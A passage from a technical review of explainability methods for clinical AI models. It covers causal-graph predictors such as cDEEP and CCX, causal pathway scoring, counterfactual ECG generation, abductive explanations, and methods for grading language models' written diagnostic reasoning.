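Other rule systems record the final decision as well. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) describes software that classifies genetic variants by applying a series of rules. For each variant, it records which rules it evaluated, the values involved, whether each condition held, and which rule finally fired and so determined the classification.

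Das and colleagues could fill much of this gap by adding a step to the trace that gives the patient's four numbers and their distances from the two groups' averages. A doctor would then see how close the decision was and that it depended on the other patients in the dataset. Fixing the group averages in advance would remove that dependence and let the system diagnose a single patient.

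## Early-warning models built on a learned causal graph

Das and colleagues wrote their disease descriptions by hand. Other developers try to learn from patients' records which variables cause which, a step called causal discovery that produces a causal graph. They then let a predictor use only the variables marked as causes, and offer routes through the graph as explanations.

### Drawing arrows from records

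The well-established PC algorithm starts by joining every pair of variables with a line, then deletes the line between any two that are unrelated once other variables are taken into account. Suppose infection, fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together. If pulse is unrelated to infection among patients with the same temperature, the algorithm deletes the line between infection and pulse, leaving infection joined to fever and fever joined to pulse.

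The records aren't enough to determine the direction of the arrows in this case. The same pattern would appear if infection caused fever and fever sped up the pulse, if a fast pulse caused fever and fever caused infection, or if fever caused both infection and a fast pulse. A doctor would immediately pick the first option, but would be using knowledge that isn't in the data.

Causal discovery also usually assumes that no unmeasured factor causes two of the variables. Mesinovic and colleagues give the example of stomach-acid drugs, which can seem to protect the heart because doctors prescribe them alongside aspirin. If the records omitted aspirin, an algorithm could draw an arrow from the acid drug to fewer heart attacks. Timing can help determine an arrow's direction, since effects don't precede causes, but a hospital record gives the time of a blood test, not when the disease began. The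 method also needs a lot of data. Splitting 200 patients into groups that match on five yes-or-no findings leaves an average of about six in each group.

### How cDEEP chooses its inputs

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes cDEEP, a neural network that estimates intensive care patients' risk of six outcomes in the next 24 hours: acute kidney injury, acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe lung failure), circulatory failure, delirium, sepsis and death. The study uses the records of 187,427 patients from two databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. The network can use 36 measurements, taken over up to 14 days, plus age, gender and ethnicity.

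Its causal discovery builds on Granger causality, an idea from economics. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if past values of the first improve forecasts of the second. Cheng and colleagues define it for a neural network by calling an input a cause of an outcome if changing the input can change the network's prediction. By that definition, the ward in the toy heart-attack formula counts as a cause of heart attacks.

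Training alternates between two steps. One improves the predictions with the graph held fixed, and the other adjusts the graph to minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that input $i$ belongs in the graph and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An input therefore tends to keep its arrow only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. Between 17 and 27 of the 39 inputs survive for each outcome. (These counts average 22, although the paper also gives an average of 18.5.)

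This is a sensible way to choose inputs, but a useful predictor isn't necessarily a cause. The graph keeps creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, as a "cause" of kidney injury. But creatinine is a sign of the damage, like troponin in the toy model. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, and Cheng and colleagues used the same rise to label their patients. The graph could not show that injury raises creatinine, because they assume that outcomes don't cause measurements. Their prediction windows cover the whole hospital stay, so some predictions probably come after the injury has begun.

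According to the supplement, titled *Causally-distilled Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, the results "may not be strictly 'causal' in the clinical sense" because the data are observational.

### From the graph to an explanation

A doctor using cDEEP's web tool can click on an outcome to see the variables with arrows into it, then click on one of those to see what influences it. One such pathway runs from chloride to blood urea nitrogen (BUN, another waste product) to circulatory failure.

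Each arrow's thickness comes from a calculation that Cheng and colleagues call the controlled direct effect. For the arrow from BUN to circulatory failure, the software replaces the patient's BUN with another value, keeps the other inputs the same, and records how much the predicted risk changes. Because this is an input intervention, the arrow has a better claim to faithfulness than anything in Yu's pathways. Its thickness describes how the network responds to that one replacement value.

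The arrow from chloride to BUN comes from a different part of the system, which forecasts the next measurements. The risk predictor takes BUN directly from the record, so changing the recorded chloride would not change the predicted risk unless chloride is also a direct input for circulatory failure. The two-step pathway joins two separate calculations that the network never performs in sequence to reach its prediction.

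It may not describe the patient's physiology either, because poor circulation deprives the kidneys of blood and raises BUN, so the second arrow could well point the wrong way. This matters because the supplement suggests BUN as a possible "intervention point" for preventing circulatory failure.

Cheng and colleagues checked the explanations against known medical mechanisms and found that they agreed. This check seems hard to fail. For ARDS, one of the selected variables is PEEP, the pressure that a ventilator maintains in the lungs between breaths. They comment that PEEP improves oxygenation, which would make it a treatment for ARDS. Doctors probably raise it because the lungs are already failing. A stricter test would ask clinicians to find a mechanism for each selected and rejected variable, without telling them which were which. If they could explain the rejected variables equally well,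 the agreement would be weak evidence for the explanations.

### Older patients, later patients and other hospitals

On patients similar to those in its training data, cDEEP had an AUROC of 0.915 for kidney injury, 0.906 for death and 0.688 for ARDS. The ARDS figure is low partly because 94.4% of the prediction points lacked the measurement needed to label them. Patients died within 24 hours of only 0.9% of the prediction points, and the AUPRC for death was 0.194, so many alarms would be false.

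The case for using only causes is that they should keep working when circumstances change. Cheng and colleagues prove that a predictor restricted to the true causes has the best worst-case error, provided that the graph is correct. They then tested cDEEP on patients aged 76 and over after training it on younger ones, and on patients admitted after 2014 after training it on earlier ones. They also continued training a copy of the network with all 39 inputs. The table gives AUROCs:

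| Outcome | Older patients, selected inputs | Older patients, all inputs | Later patients, selected inputs | Later patients, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.866 | 0.878 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| ARDS | 0.651 | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.679 |
| Circulatory failure | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Death | 0.869 | 0.894 | 0.890 | 0.915 |
| Delirium | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.769 | 0.772 |
| Sepsis | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.925 | 0.948 |

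The version with all inputs did better than the version with selected inputs in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Most of the gaps are small, and it is useful to get so close with about half the inputs. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst possible change, but they don't suggest that the discarded inputs did harm. The version with selected inputs did beat an ordinary network with all inputs in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so something in the training probably helped.

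Cheng and colleagues combined the two databases and then divided the patients by age or date, without holding out a hospital in either test. cDEEP therefore has no published accuracy for a hospital outside its training data.

In *Ultra-efficient causal deep learning for Dynamic CSA-AKI Detection Using Minimal Variables* (2023), Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, described an earlier model that predicted kidney injury after heart surgery from six inputs selected by a similar method. They built the model at two Chinese hospitals and tested it at three others, with 30,963 patients, where its average AUROC was 0.93. Two of the three belong to the same hospital group as the first two, but the third is in another city. A model with very few inputs can evidently work well at hospitals where it wasn't built. It is harder to say whether this is because the inputs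 are causes, since six strong predictors chosen by an ordinary method might do the same.

### CCX and its consistency scores

*Towards Trustworthy Explanations in Clinical AI* (Jiang, 2025) combines causal discovery with clinical rules in a framework called CCX. The PC algorithm selects features from 303 records of patients assessed for heart disease. CCX then adds a fixed list of seven features from clinical guidelines, including age and cholesterol, even if the algorithm did not select them. A predictor trains on the combined set, and SHAP explains its predictions.

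Jiang scores "explanation consistency" in three ways:

- how closely SHAP's ranking of the features matches a clinical ranking
- how often a feature pushes the risk in the opposite direction from what doctors expect
- how much the top five features change when the calculation runs on resampled data

The first two measure plausibility and the third measures stability. A model that relied on the wrong things would lose points if its explanation accurately showed them.

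CCX barely differs from an ordinary random forest on these scores. Both have a ranking agreement of 0.524, the value seven features would give if 16 of their 21 pairs were in the clinical order and five were reversed. Neither has any contradictions. Stability is 0.58 for CCX and 0.56 for the forest, and both have an AUC of 0.94. In the text, Jiang gives CCX an AUC of 0.85 and claims that it beats every baseline, which the results table doesn't support. The PC algorithm without the clinical list has perfect stability but an AUC of only 0.835. It may have left so few features that the top five could not change.

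### A correct graph and the wrong reason

A correct causal graph of the patient can still misdescribe the model. Suppose severe illness raises the risk of kidney injury by 30 percentage points, and an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys raises it by five. Doctors at the hospital that supplied the training data give the antibiotic to every severely ill patient and nobody else. Experts draw the correct graph, with arrows from illness to antibiotic, from illness to injury and from antibiotic to injury.

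Both causes are permitted inputs. In the training data they always occur together, so a network that pays a penalty for each input needs only one of them. Suppose it keeps the antibiotic:

| Patient | True risk | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness, no antibiotic | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mild illness, antibiotic | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Severe illness, no antibiotic | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Severe illness, antibiotic | 0.45 | 0.45 |

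The model predicts exactly the right risk for every patient at the training hospital, who are all in the first or last row. The graph correctly has an arrow from the antibiotic to kidney injury, but the model adds 35 points for the drug, and 30 of those are due to the illness. The graph also has an arrow from illness to injury, but nothing in the model corresponds to it. At a hospital that gives the antibiotic to mildly ill patients, the model would predict three times their true risk.

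Something similar has happened with real patients. Mesinovic and colleagues describe pneumonia models that learned to rate people with asthma as lower risk because the hospitals in the training data had treated them early and aggressively. Asthma is a medically reasonable input, so lung specialists drawing a graph would probably have allowed it.

cDEEP offers another opening for this kind of error. Each measurement comes with a marker that shows whether it is missing, and 99% of the two-hour slots have no lactate result. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so the network could raise the risk because someone ordered the test, whatever the result. An arrow from lactate would look the same either way.

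Restricting the inputs still has advantages. A model can't directly use a ward, scanner or billing code that it never receives, and a doctor can be sure that the list of permitted inputs is complete. This would have prevented the toy heart-attack model from using the ward. Restricting the inputs may also help models transfer between hospitals. Mesinovic and colleagues report that a brain-imaging model designed to ignore site-specific patterns had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 across institutions, while conventional models ranged from 0.68 to 0.85. The conventional models did slightly better at their best site but much worse at their worst, as one would expect from the theorem behind cDEEP.

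### Causally inspired and causally validated

Mesinovic and colleagues' warning about "causal-washing" applies to all of these systems. They propose tiers of evidence that separate "causally-inspired architectures" from "causally-validated discoveries". A model whose design borrows from causal theory belongs in the lower tier. To reach the higher tier, a finding needs support from several kinds of evidence, and good predictions on held-out patients are not enough.

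cDEEP and CCX both belong in the lower tier. Moving the chloride arrow up would require something like a trial that changed patients' chloride through their intravenous fluids and measured their BUN. Even then, the trial would validate a claim about patients, and the risk predictor would still read BUN straight from the record.

The distinction is useful but easy to forget. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a model in which a discovery algorithm reduced more than 200 features to 23, and they write that certain heart-rate patterns "causally influence blood pressure". Nothing they report about that model qualifies the claim for their own higher tier.

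### Scoring a whole pathway

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, offer a way to put a number on a causal story. A pathway in their sense has one or more root causes, some intermediate events and a target event to explain. Its score is

$$1-\frac{\log P(\text{all events in the pathway} \mid do(\text{root causes}))}{\log P(\text{target})}$$

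The numerator measures how surprising the pathway remains after an intervention makes the root causes happen, and the denominator measures how surprising the target was to begin with. A score of 1 means the rest of the pathway was certain to follow. A score of 0 means the pathway is as unlikely as the target it was supposed to explain, and a negative score means it is even less likely.

Suppose that 1 in 200 people has a heart attack in a given year. Suppose also that a smoker has a 2% chance of a plaque rupture that year, and that half of all ruptures cause a heart attack.

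| Pathway | Chance of the later steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking → rupture → heart attack | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Rupture → heart attack | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Smoking doubles the risk in this example but explains little about why the heart attack happened this year. Yu's pathways, which start from risk factors such as smoking, might score poorly for the same reason.

One weak step can invalidate a causal pathway. Haghighat and Janzing asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain how an imaginary man became homeless, and it produced a chain from schizophrenia to job loss, eviction, loss of family support and long-term homelessness. In separate conversations, they asked the same model how likely each step was. It gave eviction only a 5% chance of leading to the loss of family support, and the whole chain scored 0.29. Each event was believable, but not every event caused the next. The man's sibling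 had broken off contact after a psychotic episode, so the arrow to loss of family support should have come from the illness instead of the eviction.

A pathway can also fail when every link is strong. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a one-in-a-million mutation causes a tumour in 1% of carriers, nobody else gets the tumour, and the tumour always causes anaemia. The first link scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. But if 1% of people have anaemia anyway, the full pathway from mutation to anaemia scores about 0, because a carrier's chance of getting anaemia through the tumour is also only 1%.

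The score can also be too high, because labeling more events as root causes never lowers it. Haghighat and Janzing therefore prefer explanations with few root causes. They also warn that a high score doesn't prove the graph is true. They have not tried the score on clinical data, and their only applied example is the homelessness story, which uses probabilities supplied by a language model.

A tester could use the same formula to compare an explanation of the patient with an explanation of the model. In the antibiotic example, suppose that 10% of patients are severely ill and that the model sends an alert when its predicted risk is above 0.40. The target is kidney injury when explaining the patient and the alert when explaining the model. The tester can find the probabilities for the alert by editing the records and rerunning the model.

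| Root cause | Score for kidney injury | Score for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 0.60 | 0 |
| Antibiotic | 0.14 | 1 |

Severe illness is a much better explanation of the kidney injury, but it does not explain the alert at all. Kidney injury is more common here than the rare events for which Haghighat and Janzing designed the score, but the calculation is the same. Filling in the column for the patient would normally require a trial or strong causal assumptions, whereas anyone with access to the model could fill in the other column.

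## Altered ECGs and smallest sufficient sets of findings

One way to explain a model's output is to find changes to the input that would alter it, which requires only the ability to run the model. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes a method for doing this with models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). The method, GCX, redraws a patient's ECG so that the model's output goes up or down, and a doctor compares the redrawn tracing with the original.

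The usual alternative is a heatmap of the parts of the tracing that mattered to the prediction. A heatmap can highlight the T wave, the bump that ends each heartbeat, without showing whether a taller or flatter one would raise the prediction. *Signal or noise?* (2026) tested 12 heatmap methods on 873,710 ECGs. It recommends using them with caution and lists counterfactual explanations among the approaches that may work better.

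### Redrawing a heartbeat

Changing points on a tracing one by one would mostly produce noise, so GCX makes its changes through StyleGAN2, a program that generates realistic data. Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, from the same group, give the steps. A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, $w$, into a 12-lead ECG. It learned to do this from 300,000 real ECGs, while a second network tried to tell its tracings from real ones. An encoder then finds the list that best reproduces a particular patient's ECG, and the software adjusts that list in small steps:

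$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w L\big(f(G(w_t)),\ \text{target}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model being explained, $L$ measures how far its prediction is from the target, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Each step changes the list in the direction that moves the prediction toward the target fastest.

*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) includes an example in which the model gives the original tracing a 0.0005 probability of atrial fibrillation (AF), a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers, and the redrawn tracing a probability of 0.7712. In the redrawn tracing, the P wave, the small bump that the upper chambers produce, has shrunk and the beats have become irregularly spaced, both classic signs of AF.

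The software runs the model at every step, so the redrawn ECG depends on the model. It does get the higher prediction, and a different model would lead to a different redrawing. The output of Yu's pathway engine does not depend on the model in this way.

### Six models with a known answer

Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, give a fuller account of the experiments. They trained eight models on two public collections: PTB-XL, with 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, and MIMIC-IV, with 238,262 from 104,804. Six of the models estimate something that anyone can measure on the tracing:

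- the heights of the P, R and T waves
- the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the main spike
- the RR interval, from one beat to the next
- how much the RR interval varies

The other two estimate the level of potassium in the blood and detect AF.

The six simple models have little clinical use, but they are the best part of the study because a tester knows in advance what a faithful explanation should show. For example, a model that estimates the PR interval accurately must respond to that interval or to something that closely tracks it. Tiny, meaningless changes to the input can fool many neural networks, so GCX could have raised the estimated interval without lengthening the actual interval in the tracing, which would have made the tracing worthless as an explanation. In all six models, the target feature rose when GCX pushed the output up and fell when GCX pushed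 it down. Lee and colleagues report P values below 0.01 for all the differences.

No such answer exists for potassium or AF. Cardiologists know what AF looks like on an ECG, but not which of its signs this model uses, so agreement with a textbook is evidence of plausibility. The agreement is good, as these averages from 1,000 ECGs in *CoFE* show:

| Model | Feature | Original | Redrawn to raise the output |
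|---|---|---|---|
| AF | Height of the P wave | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| AF | Variation in the RR interval | 46 ms | 85 ms |
| Potassium | Height of the T wave | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium | Width of the main spike (QRS) | 96 ms | 122 ms |

The size of these changes is more informative than their P values, because with 1,000 pairs of tracings, an average shift of only 6% of the standard deviation of the differences would be statistically significant.

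For the known-answer check, the main text of the 2024 paper reports that the expected feature changed for each of the six models, but not whether the other five features stayed the same. A six-by-six table of models against features would show this. Some features would change together for physiological reasons, but if a PR-interval model's redrawn ECGs also had much taller R waves, the explanation would be misleading.

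Testing the method on a model with a known fault would also help. A researcher could add a small artificial notch to every AF tracing in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and see whether GCX draws the notch. Jang and colleagues write that GCX is most useful for well-trained models, because a model that relies on artifacts may produce ECGs that conflict with medical knowledge, but those are surely the ECGs a hospital would most want to see.

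### Changes that come along for the ride

The generator learned from real patients, in whom high potassium tends to heighten the T wave and widen the QRS at the same time. Suppose that one number in its list, $w$, controls both:

$$\text{T height} = 0.18 + 0.40\,w, \qquad \text{QRS width} = 96 + 26\,w$$

Suppose also that the potassium model uses only the T wave. To raise the estimate, GCX moves $w$ from 0 to 1. The T wave grows to 0.58 mV, and the QRS widens to 122 ms even though the model ignores it. These are the averages in the table, so we can't tell from the table whether a model uses both signs or only the T wave. The real generator has many numbers to adjust and might be able to raise the T wave alone, but the formula for the steps doesn't penalize unnecessary changes.

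The PR interval may be a real case of this. In a potassium example from Jang and Jo, the redrawn ECG has a longer PR interval, which the heatmaps for the same model don't highlight. They see this as a strength of counterfactuals, which can reveal changes that heatmaps miss. It could equally mean that the model doesn't use the PR interval and the generator changed it anyway. In the 2024 paper, the PR interval lengthened both when GCX raised the potassium estimate and when it lowered it. Both changes fit medical knowledge, but a longer PR interval can't by itself push the estimate in both directions. Lengthening only the PR interval and rerunning the model would directly test whether it affects the estimate.

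A redrawn ECG may also be unrealistic. Jang and Jo caution that their AF example may contain irregular wave shapes that AF doesn't explain. Two years earlier, the group had described similar beat-to-beat variation as typical of AF, which suggests that comparisons with textbook descriptions leave much room for interpretation. An ECG can also look natural and still be wrong. *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads* used a related type of generator to fill in missing leads. The results looked natural, but wave heights in different leads were much more closely correlated than in real ECGs. Although that task was different, a cardiologist comparing two tracings by eye would probably miss such an error in a redrawn ECG.

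Some of the difference between the tracings may come from copying errors rather than the model being explained. GCX starts from the encoder's copy of the patient's ECG, so any mistakes in the copy will look like changes that moved the prediction. Comparing the redrawn ECG with the unedited copy would exclude these mistakes. The 2024 study measured the waves with proprietary software, which makes this harder for outsiders to check. All of the study's authors work for or hold a stake in Medical AI, a company in Seoul.

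In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another, and they present a method without one. To change a scan's classification from healthy to tumour, the software finds the most similar scan that was classified as having a tumour. It takes the pixel values that were enough for that result and shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards them until the classification changes. They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generators.

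The altered patch does not have to look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues consider this useful, because a classifier that changes its answer in response to a meaningless smudge has a fault worth knowing about. However, as with deletion tests, the altered scan may be unlike anything in the training data. A generator reduces this problem but makes it harder to know which of its changes mattered.

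### Findings that fix the decision

Kelly and colleagues find their pixel values with ReX, the tool that highlighted an eyeball in the earlier brain-scan example. ReX looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the classification the same when all the other pixels are set to a fixed value, usually black. A formal abductive explanation is much stricter because it requires the decision to stay the same whatever values the other inputs take.

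Write $x$ for a patient's findings, $M$ for the model's decision and $S$ for a set of findings. $S$ is an abductive explanation if

$$M(x') = M(x)\ \text{ for every possible patient } x' \text{ who shares the findings in } S \text{ with } x$$

and if removing any finding from $S$ would break this guarantee.

Testing every possible patient one at a time is usually infeasible. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) instead use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. They translate the model into constraints and start with all of the patient's findings. They then let each finding in turn take any value and use the solver to search for a patient who shares the remaining findings but gets a different decision. If no such patient exists, the finding is unnecessary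 and they drop it permanently; otherwise, they keep it.

The toy heart-attack model is small enough to do by hand. Suppose it reports a heart attack when the risk is above 0.5, and take the smoker with high troponin on the cardiac ward:

| Finding set free | Lowest risk the solver can find | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.95 | Heart attack | Drop it |
| Ward | 0.73 | Heart attack | Drop it |
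| Troponin | 0.02 | No heart attack | Keep it |

High troponin alone is therefore the explanation, because every patient with high troponin gets the same decision from this model, whatever their other findings. The explanation leaves out the ward, even though the ward raises the score from 0.73 to 0.95, because only the decision is guaranteed to stay the same. If the hospital raised the threshold to 0.8, taking the patient off the ward would change the decision, and the explanation would become high troponin and the ward. A doctor shown the first explanation beside the score of 0.95 would not know that the ward had contributed to the score.

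A counterfactual for the same patient would change troponin to normal, which lowers the risk to 0.12. Moving the patient off the ward would not lower it enough. But a generator trained on real patients might well change both, since people with normal troponin are rarely on a cardiac ward, and might also make the patient a non-smoker. The reader couldn't tell from the result that only one of the three changes was needed.

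Abductive explanations also handle the backup routes that can mislead deletion tests. If either of two high heart enzymes is enough for the diagnosis, the solver's procedure drops the one it tests first and must then keep the other. Both possible explanations are correct, and which one the doctor sees depends on the order of testing.

*FAME* (2026), which develops a faster version of the method, distinguishes a minimal explanation, from which no finding can be removed, from a minimum explanation, which has the fewest findings possible. The procedure above guarantees a minimal explanation, but not necessarily the smallest one. It takes one question per finding, while searching for a minimum explanation can take exponentially many.

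### The price of a guarantee

Each question also becomes harder as the model grows. A typical neural network has units that pass on a positive sum and replace a negative one with zero, and the solver may have to consider both possibilities for every unit. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 100 have about $10^{30}$. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking them, but in the worst case the work still doubles with each added unit. The ECG models above take 30,000 numbers as input (12 leads, 250 readings a second, for ten seconds), so the basic procedure would need 30,000 questions about a deep network. The result would be a list of individual points on the tracing, which no doctor could use.

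Two methods reduce the computation needed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges units that behave alike and runs the checks on the smaller network, which outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output. If every value in the range leads to the same decision, the guarantee also holds for the original network. *FAME* limits the guarantee to inputs close to the patient's own. That may be enough to show that small measurement errors don't change the decision, but the guarantee no longer covers every patient who shares the findings.

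The full guarantee can also be too broad. The solver checks every allowed combination of values, including some that no patient could have, so it may keep a finding that is needed only for those impossible cases. Developers can add rules to exclude them, but the quality of the explanation then depends on the quality of the rules.

### Agreement with critical symptoms

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations to ask whether models rely on "critical symptoms", findings that are enough for a clinician to diagnose a condition. They trained three simple models: a single-layer neural network, logistic regression, and a classifier fitted by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The data covered 569 breast tumours, 303 patients assessed for heart disease, and 1,242 technology workers surveyed about mental health. They reduced every input to yes or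 no.

Sonna and Grastien, rather than clinicians, identified the critical symptoms by searching the training data for combinations of findings that never occurred in a patient without the disease. For each patient with such a combination, they checked whether the model could reach its diagnosis without using that combination. If it could, they counted the case as misaligned.

| Data | Critical combination | Patients | Best model (SGD) | Worst model (neural network) |
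|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Few dents in the outlines of the cell nuclei, and low texture | 180 | About 14% aligned | Less than 14% aligned |
| Heart disease | Female, typical angina, no major vessels visible on fluoroscopy | 37 | More than 94% aligned | About 86% aligned |

All the models diagnosed all of these patients as positive, so accuracy alone would have shown no difference between the models. For heart disease, the best and worst models differed by about three patients. The combination for mental health covered only 16 people, and Sonna and Grastien did not pursue it further.

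The breast cancer result has a more serious problem, because the labels appear to be reversed. The paper counts 357 positive diagnoses, but 357 is the number of benign tumours in the dataset. Pathologists would also expect smooth nuclei in a benign tumour, so the "critical symptom" of cancer is probably a sign that the patient doesn't have it. The heart data may have the same fault, since the paper counts 165 patients as positive and the original records have 164 without heart disease. The calculations could still correctly identify the findings that the models' predictions depend on, but they can't show agreement with clinicians.

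The test is also less strict than the definition of alignment, which requires every abductive explanation to contain the whole critical combination. The software lets all the findings in the combination vary at once and checks whether the remaining findings are sufficient for the prediction. A heart disease model whose predictions depended only on the fluoroscopy result and the patient's age would pass, even though sex and angina had no effect. This could explain some of the high alignment on heart disease, where the fluoroscopy result was the most influential single finding for two of the models.

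Sonna and Grastien recognize that the definition may be too strict, because a model can have a second good reason for a diagnosis. They propose accepting a case if at least one explanation contains the critical combination. Clinicians may find a list of what each model relies on more useful. In the mental health data, the models predicted who had sought treatment. The most influential finding was being a US citizen for two models and having medical coverage for the third. Both could plausibly affect whether someone seeks treatment, but they are poor evidence that someone is ill.

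### No chain of mechanisms

Both methods stay tied to the model by leaving out the medical explanation. For the toy patient, one shows that high troponin is enough to settle the decision, and the other shows that normal troponin would reverse it. Neither mentions a ruptured plaque, which is correct here because the formula doesn't include one.

In one series of GCX tracings, the probability of AF climbs from 0.01 to 0.92 while the P wave fades and the rhythm becomes more irregular. The order of the tracings comes from the search through the generator's numbers and doesn't show the disease developing, though it could easily be read that way. A doctor who wants to know how the disease led to the finding needs another source, such as Yu's graph, and that part of the explanation would again be post-hoc.

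## Scoring the written reasoning

A language model writes its reasoning in words, so it can supply the medical story that altered ECGs and sufficient sets of findings leave out. Researchers usually grade that text by comparing it with other texts, an expert's reasoning or a rubric. These methods are therefore structural checks and ratings, not interventions.

### Turning a diagnosis into a graph

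In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026), a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, compared models' texts with one another. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, diagnosed 50 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their answers. Each model diagnosed each case under three prompts, which produced 750 texts. One prompt was only a request for possible diagnoses with probabilities. The other two added an instruction to challenge the leading diagnosis and then keep or revise it.

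Medical educators think that experienced doctors reuse mental templates for patients with similar problems. If models do the same, their written reasoning should be more alike for similar cases than for dissimilar ones.

To test this, Patel had GPT-5.4 convert each text into a graph. The nodes include findings, diagnoses and general descriptions such as "acute-onset". The edges show which findings support a diagnosis, count against it or distinguish it from another, and how the model revised its diagnosis. In one graph, the leading diagnosis is at first idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, with a probability of 60%. Nodules and swollen lymph nodes then count against it, and the model switches to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, at 65%. Patel checked 30 graphs against their texts and found 98.4% of the edges correct.

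The similarity of two graphs is a weighted average of five comparisons and ranges from 0 to 1. Three of the comparisons measure label overlap, the number of labels the graphs share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If each graph has 20 findings and they share one, the overlap is 1/39, or 0.026. The other two compare the graphs' structure, namely how often each pattern of nodes and edges occurs and what share of the edges separate one diagnosis from another.

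Similar cases scored 0.475 on average and dissimilar cases 0.472. Patel also compared different models' graphs of the same case. Pairs of models that both got the diagnosis right scored 0.488, and pairs that both got it wrong scored 0.484.

### The models or the measure

The paper's subtitle attributes this to the models, which it credits with "Competence Without Consistency". But the measure would have had trouble detecting consistency. Here is how the score for similar cases breaks down under the most structured prompt:

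| Comparison | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of nodes and edges | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.306 |
| Share of edges separating diagnoses | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.098 |
| General descriptions | 0.10 | about 0.5 | 0.051 |
| Diagnoses | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Findings | 0.15 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.456 |

Nearly all of the score comes from the graphs' form, which the prompt and extraction rules make similar for any two cases. Most of the rest comes from pairs of graphs with no general descriptions, which the formula counts as a perfect match. Findings and diagnoses have 45% of the weight but contribute about 0.3% of the score. When Patel shuffled the labels at random, the score was 0.466, slightly higher than for similar cases. Patel acknowledges that the score is "content-insensitive by construction".

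The figure of 0.488 supports the same conclusion. Both models in those pairs had read about the same patient and named the right disease, yet their graphs were barely more alike than graphs of different patients. Their reasoning probably had more in common than that. The labels also vary between extractions of the same text. The overlap in content was only 0.43 when GPT-5.4 did both extractions, and 0.125 when Claude Opus 4.7 did the second. The labels keep the text's wording, so "fever" and "temperature of 39 °C" would probably count as different findings. When Patel tried matching findings by meaning, their overlap rose only from 0.002 to 0.003, so differences in wording may not fully explain the low overlap.

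The cases treated as similar may not have been very similar either. Patel grouped them mainly by organ system, and five puzzling lung cases could easily each require a different line of reasoning. No doctors worked through the same cases, so nobody knows how consistent an expert would be on this measure.

When content alone was compared, similar cases did overlap slightly more than dissimilar ones (0.0021 versus 0.0006), and this held for every combination of model and prompt. Patel considers the difference real but far too small to indicate shared templates, and says that the study doesn't prove that the models lack them. That conclusion is fair, and more cautious than the subtitle. A useful next test would be to have a model diagnose the same patient twice, with the notes reworded the second time. If those two texts also scored about 0.47, the measure could not be used to answer the original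 question.

The near-identical scores for right and wrong diagnoses therefore don't show that the reasoning behind them was equally good. The graphs are more informative about a single text. The most structured prompt increased explicit comparison between diagnoses by 33%, which a teacher or developer might well want to measure.

### Marking against a reference

Another approach is to compare the text with reasoning already known to be good. *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning* (2026) does this with graphs and uses a language model to match nodes that mean the same thing, so differences in wording should matter less.

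*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes MedR-Bench, which compares individual reasoning steps instead. It contains 1,453 cases from published case reports, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment. GPT-4o extracted the reference reasoning from the reports' discussion sections and also does the scoring.

If a model writes ten steps and two only repeat the patient's record, its *efficiency* is 8/10. For each of the other eight, GPT-4o searches the web, summarizes the top three pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. If seven do, the *factuality* is 7/8. If the reasoning covers three of the four steps in the reference, its *completeness* is 3/4. Human checkers found GPT-4o's decisions 98% accurate for efficiency, 99% for factuality and 90% for completeness.

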